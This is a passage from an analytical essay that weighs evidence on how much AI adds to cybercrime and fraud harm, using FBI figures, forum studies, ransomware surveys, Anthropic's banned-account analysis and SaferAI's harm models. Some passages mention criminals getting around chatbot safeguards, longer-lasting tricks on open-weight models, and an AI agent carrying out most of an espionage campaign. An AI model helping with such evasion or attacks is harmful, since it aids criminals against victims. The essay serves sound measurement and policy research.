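In 2025, British losses to both kinds of impersonation scam fell, while losses from government impersonation reported to the FBI almost doubled, from $406 million to $798 million. The categories don't match exactly, but criminals in both countries had access to much the same AI. A worldwide total would hide these opposite trends and the differences in banking rules, warnings and reporting that might explain them.

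The worldwide totals are also much less certain. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two companies that sell fraud detection estimate that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025. That is more than the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues give for all cybercrime.

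## What does current data show about criminals' use of AI?

Criminals clearly use AI, but estimates of how much vary widely. In 2026, the FBI linked AI to about 4% of the losses reported to it, a study of criminal forums found little disruption from AI, and a survey found that attackers had used AI against 84% of ransomware victims. These findings measure different things, and none measures added harm.

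### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 data. It recorded 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related complaints | Share of that type's complaints | AI-related losses | Share of that type's losses |
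|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |

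The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI. A complaint from someone who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade shares with AI could therefore get the label even if the scammer never used any. This may partly explain why investment fraud stands out in the table, although the FBI also describes real uses of AI, such as AI-generated videos of celebrities recommending a scheme.

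The figures for each type may also be too low, because 8,868 of the AI-related complaints don't appear under any type. The types in the FBI's breakdown, including those not shown here, add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

The overall count probably misses a lot of AI use, because a victim who receives a fluent message can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The FBI says the gap between AI-related investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses (more than $8 billion) shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* draws a similar conclusion. The gap is weaker evidence, because it would look the same if most investment scammers had not used AI.

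People aged 60 and over made 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. They may encounter AI less often than younger victims or be less likely to recognise it.

Even if the FBI misses most AI use, its $893 million figure could overstate the added harm, because it includes money that victims would have lost anyway. If AI raised losses from the frauds that used it by 10%, only about $81 million of the $893 million would be added harm. If criminals had used AI in frauds worth five times as much, the same 10% increase would mean about $406 million in added harm, still less than half of the FBI's figure.

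Losses averaged about $145,000 in AI-related investment complaints, 24% more than the $117,000 in other investment complaints, but this difference may overstate the uplift from AI. Gangs with more money and staff may steal more from each victim and also adopt AI sooner. People who lose more may also describe the fraud in more detail and so be more likely to mention AI.

The FBI has no earlier count to compare with this one. If its 2026 figure is higher, criminals may have used AI more, or victims may have become quicker to suspect it.

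### Discussions on criminal forums

Criminals know whether they used AI, and some discuss it online. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied these discussions using CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected from underground forums and chat channels. They searched for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

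Many of these threads have little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt". Hughes and colleagues therefore read a smaller sample of about 3,200 threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics in the archive. A language model picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, and the researchers warn that relying on those picks alone would have made AI coding look much more common than it was.

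Criminals had the most success with AI in schemes that already relied on high volume and low profits. They used it to fill spam websites that earn advertising money, to run social media bots and to write cheap e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used it for messages, pictures and cloned voices, but still had to do much of the work themselves. Some people sold fake nude images of real women for about a dollar each, which does serious harm that financial statistics don't record.

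AI helped much less with hacking. Experienced programmers saved some time on routine code, often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners gained little, since they could already get ready-made attack tools and didn't know enough to correct the AI's mistakes. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software vulnerability, and almost no discussion of AI agents running the business side of cybercrime. Several sellers advertised chatbots for criminals, but the apparent developers of one admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

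AI took business away from some criminals. Romance scammers complained that potential victims were turning to companion chatbots instead, and owners of spam websites lost visitors when Google began to answer searches with AI summaries. AI could therefore reduce the total amount of some types of crime even while the remaining criminals use it more.

The forums in the archive are open to anyone, so the study leaves out invitation-only groups, larger gangs and people who only talk privately. Hughes and colleagues saw little evidence of deepfake fraud against companies on these forums, and suspect that the groups behind it are more professional. The operators of the scam compounds that cause much of the reported fraud probably don't discuss their methods there either.

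The researchers reply that if AI had given criminals a large advantage, others would have started selling tools and guides for it, as they did with earlier innovations. This is a good argument about ordinary hackers, who buy much of what they use, but a weaker one about a gang with its own programmers, which has good reason to keep a profitable method secret. Some sellers may also have moved to Telegram or Discord.

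The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study whose message to industry was "don't panic yet". The researchers were more worried about companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill. AI would add harm this way even if the criminals never used it themselves, and that harm would not be included in a count of criminals' AI use.

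### Surveys of ransomware victims

The 84% figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, and CBS News brought it to a wide audience in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). Semperis sells products that protect and restore the systems companies use to manage logins. Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026) reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

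Semperis and the CBS headline present the result as 84% of attacks, but CBS's opening sentence describes it as 84% of surveyed victims. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. A company that was attacked four times, once with AI, could count fully towards the 84% even though AI was involved in a quarter of its attacks.

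The 84% figure also covers attacks that involved AI "in some way". Some 40% of respondents reported an AI-based attack, and 44% said that attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI agents or systems. These shares add up to exactly 84%, which may be a coincidence. But if they are separate groups, fewer than half of the victims said that the attacker had used AI to attack them.

The organisations in the survey also seem unlike other ransomware victims. Some 59% had paid a ransom, compared with about 20% in Coveware's recent cases and Chainalysis's estimate of 28% for 2025. Almost a fifth reported a physical intrusion by the attackers, and 23% reported swatting, a false emergency call meant to send police to someone's home. Either Semperis reached unusually hard-hit organisations or some respondents interpreted the questions broadly.

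Most victims probably cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. Investigators sometimes find good evidence, such as a prompt left in malware, and a company may have records of someone misusing its own AI agent. A polished email is weak evidence, since people could write those before ChatGPT. The staff who answer surveys about attacks are often responsible for the defences that failed, so they may prefer to blame an advanced attacker.

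In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of victims surveyed said that AI had made the attack more effective. This comes closer to measuring added harm, but the victims could not see how the same attack would have gone without AI. The figure also doesn't show whether AI made the attacks slightly more effective or turned failures into successes.

Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had materially improved the attacks that lead to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026). His assessment was fairly cautious, even though Proofpoint sells email security and benefits if companies worry about AI-written phishing.

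### Accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies can tell from their own records whether someone used their models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid or weaken a target's defences. Only 6.5%, or 54 accounts, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues found that these 54 accounts had the highest average risk score.

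Each account gets a score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and methods, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activities carry more risk. The second claim has some support, because accounts in the later months asked for more help with work inside networks. But a rise in the share of accounts with at least a medium score doesn't show that the number of attackers grew. Suppose the first sample had 100 accounts with at least a medium score and 200 with a low score, a share of 33%. If the next sample also had 100 accounts with at least a medium score but only 79 with a low score, the share would rise to 56%.

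The selection of accounts is a concern because Guru and colleagues chose ones that Anthropic knew enough about to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The scores also include potential harm, so an account can score highly even if no attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues don't estimate how many victims the account holders had or how much money they took.

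One case shows that AI can carry out much of a serious attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which people set the overall direction while an AI agent explored networks, broke into systems and collected data. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Anthropic gave them the maximum risk score of 100. They used 30 of the catalogue's methods, fewer than some low-risk accounts, so counting methods would not have identified them. Espionage like this may do great damage without adding to ransomware or fraud totals.

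Anthropic also can't see what happens on other companies' models. Someone it bans can switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, or run a model on their own computer. Hughes and colleagues note that AI companies generally don't release the data behind their threat reports, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the reports or combine them into a total.

### Falling barriers and open-weight models

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has become more useful to criminals since the forum study ended. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported in July that restricted access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change tactics were starting to hold criminals back less. Underground markets were selling modified AI models and AI-powered hacking services, and hackers were adding AI to methods they already used, which is easier than automating a whole attack.

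The security company Sysdig described an attack it called JadePuffer, in which one hacker used AI agents to do most of the work, including stealing data and negotiating with the victim. A Sysdig specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. But Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, noticed that the AI may have invented the Bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack did not encrypt the data in a way that allowed recovery.

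If Walton is right about both, a victim who paid would have lost the money and the data, and the hacker would have earned nothing. An attack like that causes harm, but it would not appear in a total of gangs' income. The case also suggests that AI can help unskilled people start attacks before it can help them make money, which would limit how many of them continue.

In another case Axios describes, a lone hacker completed an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. This speed could add a lot of harm if the hacker uses the extra time to attack more victims, but much less if something else limits the hacker, such as the difficulty of collecting and laundering the money. Both cases come from companies that sell security services, and companies tend to publicise striking cases. We can therefore use them as evidence of what has become possible, but not to estimate how common it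 is.

Open-weight models matter because no company can ban someone who runs one on their own computer. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum users increasingly struggled to get around the safeguards on commercial chatbots after late 2024, and most tricks worked for only a few days or a week. A trick for an open-weight model keeps working because the developer can't update a copy that someone has already downloaded. But forum users found the models they could run themselves slower and generally much less capable than commercial chatbots.

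By July 2026, open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models, according to Axios. Walton said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models require technical expertise and a lot of computing power. Neither Axios nor Hughes and colleagues report how many criminals use open-weight models.

The AI companies' data would also be distorted if criminals switched to open-weight models. If half of the criminals on Claude moved to models on their own computers, Anthropic would ban fewer accounts, and misuse would appear to fall even though just as many criminals were using AI.

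### Why the findings differ so much

| Evidence | Whom it covers | Period | What counts as AI use | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | Victims who complained to IC3 | 2025 | A reference to AI in the complaint | About 4% of losses |
| Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open criminal forums | November 2022 to December 2025 | Posts about using AI | Some adoption, little disruption |
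| Semperis | 1,200 professionals at organisations hit by ransomware | Survey published in 2026 | A victim's report that the attack involved AI in some way | 84% of victims |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Activity that Anthropic recorded | Share with at least medium risk up from 33% to 56% |

The FBI's 4% and Semperis's 84% differ partly because they cover different crimes, since most of the FBI's 4% is investment fraud. But the gap is even wider for ransomware alone, where only 0.4% of complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. Semperis asked victims about AI, while the FBI counts it only if it comes up in a complaint, and many victims would not think to mention it or have any way of knowing whether AI was used.

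Criminals were probably also using AI more by the time of the Semperis survey, given the cases from mid-2026, but that growth is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.4% and 84%.

An invented example shows how all of these findings could be accurate. Suppose that gangs carry out 100 ransomware attacks and use a chatbot in 84 of them, mostly to translate messages or tidy up code. Five of the attacks would have failed without AI, so the added harm is five attacks. Only one victim notices the use of AI and mentions it in a complaint. A survey would find AI in 84% of attacks if every victim knew whether it had been used, but complaints would mention it in only 1%. A researcher who talked to the gangs would hear that little had changed.

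Now suppose 40 of the attacks would have failed without AI. The added harm would be eight times as large, but the survey would still show 84% and the complaints 1%. Only the researcher might notice the difference, if the gangs were willing to talk about it.

The evidence shows that criminals use AI for fraud, spam, harassment and malicious software, and that a few attackers have let AI agents do most of the work. The share of crimes that involve AI is unknown, because victims often can't tell whether it was used and each AI company sees only its own users. The forum study is the best available evidence on low-level cybercrime up to the end of 2025, and it suggests that AI added little harm. There is too little evidence to say how much harm AI has added when used by organised gangs, or by anyone with the more capable models of 2026.

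## How large an AI effect could the statistics detect?

Individual crimes rarely show how much difference AI made, but a large enough effect should be visible in yearly totals. How large it must be depends on how much the totals change for other reasons. The losses victims report to the FBI are a useful test because the series covers several years before and after ChatGPT's release. The 2019 figure below comes from the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, and the rest are from the FBI's report for 2025.

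| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | – |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Growth averaged 36% a year. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, was about 18 percentage points.

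If AI added 20 points to growth in an otherwise average year, losses would rise by 56% instead of 36%. That rate is only slightly more than one standard deviation above the average, and losses grew faster in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If growth varies randomly around a constant average, these six rates give a 95% range for the next year of about −13% to 85%. AI would have to add about 49 points to push an average year above that range. Applied to the 2025 total, that is $10 billion of extra reported losses in one year.

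A 20% uplift adds more than 20 points to growth because it multiplies the whole total. It would raise average growth from 36% to 63% (1.36 × 1.2 = 1.63), which is still just below the growth in 2021. Under the central estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues, a 20% uplift would add $100 billion of harm worldwide, yet it might not be detectable in the FBI's total.

Growth has been steadier since 2022, so a sudden jump might stand out more now, but three years are too few to establish what is normal. The 95% range based on those years alone is still about 29 points either side of the average, and the figures already include any effect AI has had.

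Waiting for more data improves detection very slowly. If AI raised annual growth by 20 percentage points, an analyst would need about 13 years of data on each side of the change for an 80% chance of detecting it. A 5-point effect would require nearly 200 years on each side.

### What else moves the total

Cryptocurrency explains much of the growth in losses before ChatGPT. Total losses rose by $3.4 billion in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, and investment fraud accounts for $1.9 billion of that rise. KSL's *FBI says $10B lost to online fraud in 2022* attributes the jump to a near-tripling in reports of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Cryptocurrency prices also affect total losses, since complaints involving cryptocurrency made up 54% of reported losses in 2025. When prices rise, the same stolen coins are worth more dollars, and more people want to invest.

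The pandemic had a different effect, with complaints rising by 69% in 2020 but losses by only 20%. According to ASIS International, reports of internet fraud have not fallen much since then.

Police action can lower total reported losses or slow their growth. The FBI estimates that its warnings to victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud saved them $226 million in 2025, equal to about 1% of all reported losses. Joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests linked to fraudulent call centres that year. An American strike force against scam compounds works with the Treasury's sanctions office, which could make it harder for gangs to move money.

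Changes in reporting can be as large as the AI effect an analyst is looking for. When the FBI infiltrated the ransomware gang Hive, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. If that share rose to 25%, complaints would increase by a quarter even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Changes to refund rules can similarly affect the number of complaints.

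Definitions also change. The FBI's 2023 report gives two counts of phishing complaints for 2022. A chart shows 300,497, while a table that combines phishing with spoofing (faking the sender's identity) shows 321,136. Both show 298,878 for 2023, so complaints fell by 0.5% in the chart and 7% in the table. The chart probably leaves spoofing out of the earlier years but includes it in 2023.

### Comparing before and after ChatGPT

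The simplest way to look for an AI effect is to compare the years before and after a model's release, but the result depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or dollars. The FBI's loss total grew by an average of 45% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2023 to 2025, which would suggest that ChatGPT slowed cybercrime. In dollars, the average annual increase went from $2.3 billion before ChatGPT's release to $3.5 billion after it, which would suggest the opposite. Neither comparison removes the effects of cryptocurrency, the pandemic or anything else that changed.

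Other measures show larger changes. *Send to which account?* (2025) cites a report by the security company SlashNext of a 1,265% rise in malicious phishing emails, which a news headline linked to ChatGPT. Yet phishing complaints to the FBI did not rise in 2023. Both could be accurate if filters blocked most of the extra emails, but then the rise in emails would be a very poor measure of harm.

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used a more careful method called an interrupted time series. They fitted a line to weekly reports of malicious activity and allowed it to jump and change slope when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022:

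**reports in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × (0 before the release, 1 after) + β₃ × weeks since the release + error**

Here β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. They applied this to two websites where people report abuse:

| | Malicious internet addresses (AbuseIPDB) | Cryptocurrency scams (Chainabuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
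| Trend before the release (β₁) | +14,110 a week | +4.2 a week |
| Immediate jump (β₂) | +1.12 million | +722 |
| Change in the trend (β₃) | −16,670 a week | +10.2 a week |

The jumps are about 24% for malicious addresses and 76% for cryptocurrency scams, relative to the level the earlier trend had reached by then. Both jumps are statistically significant, so something probably changed around that time.

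ChatGPT is less likely to have caused the whole change. Criminals would need time to learn what a new tool could do, so we would expect a gradual rise more than an immediate jump. The trend in malicious addresses weakened after the release, though not significantly. The trend in cryptocurrency scams became steeper, but the change was no longer significant (p = 0.26) in a second model that allowed for Bitcoin's price and the similarity of neighbouring weeks. The jump in scam reports remained significant in that model, with a wide 95% interval of 58 to 1,342 a week.

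The study also has no comparison group, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in late 2022. More people using the two websites could have produced the same jumps. Luu and Samuel advise caution about causation.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages that people discussed on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get a reply, such as texts apparently sent to a wrong number. Both chatbots and cheap phishing kits, which contain what a beginner needs to set up a campaign, became widely available in those years, so the timing of the rise fits either explanation.

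### Comparing countries and languages

A better design compares a group that AI should affect strongly with one it should affect less. If losses rise by 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, the estimated effect is 40 percentage points. Economists call this "difference in differences". It removes the effect of any cause that affects both groups equally, but it works only if losses in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

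*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes several uses of this design outside crime. In one, researchers compared programmers in Italy during the country's ban on ChatGPT with programmers in France and Austria, who still had access. The ban made programmers in Italy less likely to release new software. A similar study of fraud would be harder because most victims may live in a different country from the criminal, so researchers would have to know where the criminals work. Criminals can also hide their location to get around a ban.

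Languages offer another comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, reports that scam compounds use ChatGPT and the translation tools Google Translate and DeepL to overcome language barriers. If AI opened up new markets this way, fraud should have grown faster among people whose languages few scammers spoke than among English speakers, whom scammers could already reach. The FBI's counts of complaints from abroad seem to fit:

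| Country | Complaints in 2023 | Complaints in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 551 | 5,764 | +946% |
| Brazil | 1,305 | 2,686 | +106% |
| Germany | 1,571 | 3,056 | +95% |
| Philippines | 1,510 | 2,725 | +80% |
| Australia | 1,576 | 2,069 | +31% |
| Canada | 6,601 | 7,479 | +13% |
| United Kingdom | 288,355 | 4,106 | −99% |

The British figure shows why this table is poor evidence. Fraud in Britain did not fall by 99%, so the way British complaints reach the FBI, or the way the FBI counts them, must have changed. A similar change may explain the tenfold rise in Japan. The Philippines also fits the theory poorly, since English is an official language there and complaints grew almost as fast as in Germany.

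National bank records or victimisation surveys would be much better for this purpose, as long as each country kept its own method constant. Researchers could then compare growth rates even if the countries defined fraud differently. They would still have to account for differences in banking rules and for gangs that recruited native speakers instead of using AI.

### Comparing types of crime

Researchers can also compare crimes that AI should help with to crimes where it should matter less. The FBI's figures allow a rough comparison. The persuasion group below consists of investment fraud, business email compromise, tech support fraud, romance fraud and government impersonation. The comparison group consists of card and cheque fraud, and non-payment or non-delivery.

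| Period | Growth in losses, persuasion | Growth in losses, comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | 48% | 7% | 41 points |
| 2022 to 2025 | 99% | 44% | 55 points |
| 2023 to 2025 | 64% | 63% | 1 point |

Starting from 2022, the last year before criminals could make much use of ChatGPT, the persuasion frauds grew by 55 points more than the other group. This is weak evidence of an AI effect because the two groups were already diverging. In the single year before, the persuasion frauds had grown by 41 points more, mostly because of investment fraud. The difference almost disappears if the comparison starts from 2023.

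AI can affect the comparison group too. It can write the pages of a fake online shop, which would raise non-delivery losses and hide part of AI's effect. Criminals may also switch from card fraud to investment fraud because AI has made investment fraud more profitable. The difference between the groups would then exaggerate the added harm, because some of the growth in investment fraud would have replaced card fraud.

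A narrower comparison would work better. Researchers could use one country's bank records to compare scams that rely on long conversations with scams that don't. They could choose the groups before looking at the results, then check that the two rose and fell together over several years before ChatGPT.

### Counting claims per insured firm

For attacks on companies, the number of claims per insured firm avoids some of these problems. It doesn't rise just because an insurer gains customers, and firms have a financial reason to report an attack. If 1,000 of an insurer's 100,000 customers make a claim in a year, chance alone would move that number by only about 6% either way, which makes the claim rate far more precise than the FBI's total.

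The insurer could therefore notice a fairly small change in how often its customers suffer attacks, but it would still have to find the cause. It may have started to insure riskier firms or to demand better security. To help rule out such causes, it could compare claims for email fraud with claims for another kind of attack among the same customers.

### GovAI's indicators and expert panel

Lukosiute and colleagues propose an alternative that does not depend on finding AI's effect in total losses, since their own 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has three steps:

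1. Choose a set of attack chains, the sequences of steps that criminals follow in each major type of crime, and weight them by their share of total damage.
2. For each type, choose measurable signs that criminals are using AI or gaining from it. Examples include AI-generated code in malicious software, changes in the workforce of fraud operations, and more sophisticated attacks in the data that security products collect.
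3. Have a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists review the evidence periodically. They would estimate whether AI's cumulative uplift had crossed a threshold, such as 20% more damage from one type of crime.

Suppose investment fraud causes 50% of the damage, business email compromise 30% and ransomware 20%, and the panel estimates uplifts of 20%, 5% and 10%. The overall uplift is 10% + 1.5% + 2%, or 13.5%. This result depends heavily on the weights. If they were based on losses reported to the FBI, investment fraud would have a weight of 41% and ransomware less than 0.2%, so even a doubling of ransomware would barely change the result. The panel would need a baseline that includes recovery costs, so this approach still faces the problems of measuring cybercrime.

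The main objection to the proposed indicators is that most of them measure criminals' use of AI instead of added harm. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found that monthly mentions of AI rose twentyfold, from 1.4 before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 after it. Losses reported to the FBI only doubled between 2022 and 2025, and they had been growing faster before that. Even among Dread posts that shared knowledge, most discussion of AI was on the hacking board, with much less on the boards for fraud and stolen cards. Hughes and colleagues likewise found much interest in AI but little disruption.

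Tests of AI models have the opposite limitation, because they show what help criminals could get from a model but not whether criminals use it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models held longer conversations about fraud and cybercrime tasks. Police and policy officials checked that the scenarios were realistic. The models gave limited useful help when testers did not use advanced methods to get around safeguards. This is some evidence against a large uplift from those models through information alone, but it doesn't cover the time a scammer saves by having AI answer victims.

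Changes in the workforce could reveal that kind of saving. Frank on Fraud (2025) reports that about 87% of workers in scam compounds spend their days on repetitive text conversations, citing research that included interviews with 145 people who had worked in them. AI could plausibly take over much of that work. But Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the number of trafficked workers could fall if AI is cheaper than forced labour, or rise if AI makes each worker more profitable. The workforce could also shrink because police raided a compound.

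The objection is therefore right about each indicator on its own, but combining indicators can be more informative. If a compound halves its workforce while its cryptocurrency income stays the same, AI may well have replaced the workers, whereas if its income halves too, the compound has probably just shrunk. Even in the first case, AI would have lowered the gang's costs without yet increasing victims' losses, and harm would increase only if the gang used the savings to reach more people.

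The panel would have to use judgement for that last step from use to harm. Its members could test their judgement by forecasting figures such as the next year's losses from impersonation scams. But their estimates of AI's uplift couldn't be checked this way, because nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred without AI.

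## How is added harm estimated from a baseline?

Yearly totals can hide a large AI effect, so some researchers estimate the effect from the parts of an attack instead. The most detailed attempt for cybercrime is by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, who published it in December 2025. For one kind of attack at a time, they calculate the harm without AI, estimate how AI changes each part of the calculation, and compare the results. The calculation multiplies their four factors:

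**yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $20 million of harm a year. If AI raises all four factors by 10%, harm rises by 46% to about $29.3 million, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.46. The 10% gain in the chance of success is a relative increase, from 5% to 5.5%, whereas a gain of 10 percentage points, to 15%, would triple the harm by itself.

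A rise of about 4.7% in each factor is enough to raise harm by 20%. AI could therefore raise harm by 20% while an analyst who looked only at the number of attackers, or only at the average loss, saw a change of less than 5%. Ransomware and fraud figures often change by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Estimating the harm without AI

Murray and colleagues first combined types of attacker, target and method into possible scenarios. They kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that were common in the past and dropped unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates. They also kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are not a representative sample of cybercrime.

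The scenario published in full is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. Gangs of about ten people get in through flaws in internet-facing software, copy a firm's data and then lock its systems.

| Factor, without AI | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success | – | 6.4% | – |
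| Ransom per success, averaged over payers and non-payers | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Damage per success is the ransom plus the recovery cost, which total about $0.8 million. Multiplying the most likely values (10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million) gives about $102 million a year.

The estimate of ten gangs comes from narrowing down a group of about 700 active affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. It assumes that 200 of these are gangs of the right kind, then that 80 of those target firms of this size, 32 of the 80 both steal and lock data, and about 10 of the 32 get in through software flaws. Several of these shares are guesses. For example, the estimate assumes that 40% of the gangs both steal and lock data, although three of its sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware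 cases. A share of 90% would give about 21 gangs and more than double the baseline, to roughly $215 million.

The figure of 200 attempts a year is a compromise. It is above the maximum of about 150 that a gang could manage, as suggested by staff time, but below the 350 suggested by historical data.

The 6.4% figure combines the chances of nine steps that must all succeed. For example, the estimated chance is 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code and 70% for gaining higher privileges. If AI raised the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 66%, total harm would rise by 10%. AI could improve a step much less if it already worked 90% of the time.

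As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the gangs' ransom income up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis first traced for 2024. This supports the ransom estimate but doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage.

### Estimating what AI changes

Murray and colleagues connected AI's abilities to the four factors using the hacking exercises in Cybench and the real software flaws in BountyBench, a benchmark drawn from programmes that pay people to find such flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI able to solve every task up to a certain level. The experts then estimated each factor, such as how many gangs there would be and how often each would attack.

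Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. They covered only the ransomware scenario above, which still required 50 estimates from each expert (ten factors at five levels of AI ability). For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons online and revised their answers.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

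The last step is a simulation that repeats the same calculation many thousands of times. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The results show how likely different totals are.

The simulation is necessary because multiplying the most likely values can badly understate the average. For example, the most likely number of gangs is 10, but it could be 40. Even if 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the formula that Murray and colleagues use for such ranges would give an average of 13.5. That alone would raise expected harm by 35%, which is more than many plausible AI effects would.

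### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Phishing by amateurs rose the most. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Claude explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so part of the fall may come from the method.

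The human experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack. Their reasons show why:

- **Number of gangs:** some thought AI would let new criminals in. Others replied that the main barrier isn't technical, since a newcomer has to be accepted by an established ransomware group. One such group, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.
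- **Attempts:** AI could save a lot of time on finding and exploiting flaws, but gangs might not want the attention that more attacks would bring.
- **Ransoms:** AI might find more damaging data to threaten victims with, but what a firm pays depends heavily on its size and its policy on paying.

These disagreements are mostly about how criminals and victims behave, and better hacking tests would not settle them. Claude's estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts' for quantities and much lower for the rise in total harm, in some cases less than a tenth as large. The results for the other eight scenarios might therefore be too low.

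The ranges are also wide. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, 90% of the simulation's results based on Claude's estimates fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, so the model is too imprecise to show whether AI has raised harm by 20%.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree, which seems right. The models also leave out how defenders would respond, and the nine narrow scenarios they cover don't add up to a worldwide total. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with yearly harm, so that a predicted tenfold rise that never appears would prompt a review. This comparison could reveal a very large error, but not an error of 20%.

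### When the factors do not simply multiply

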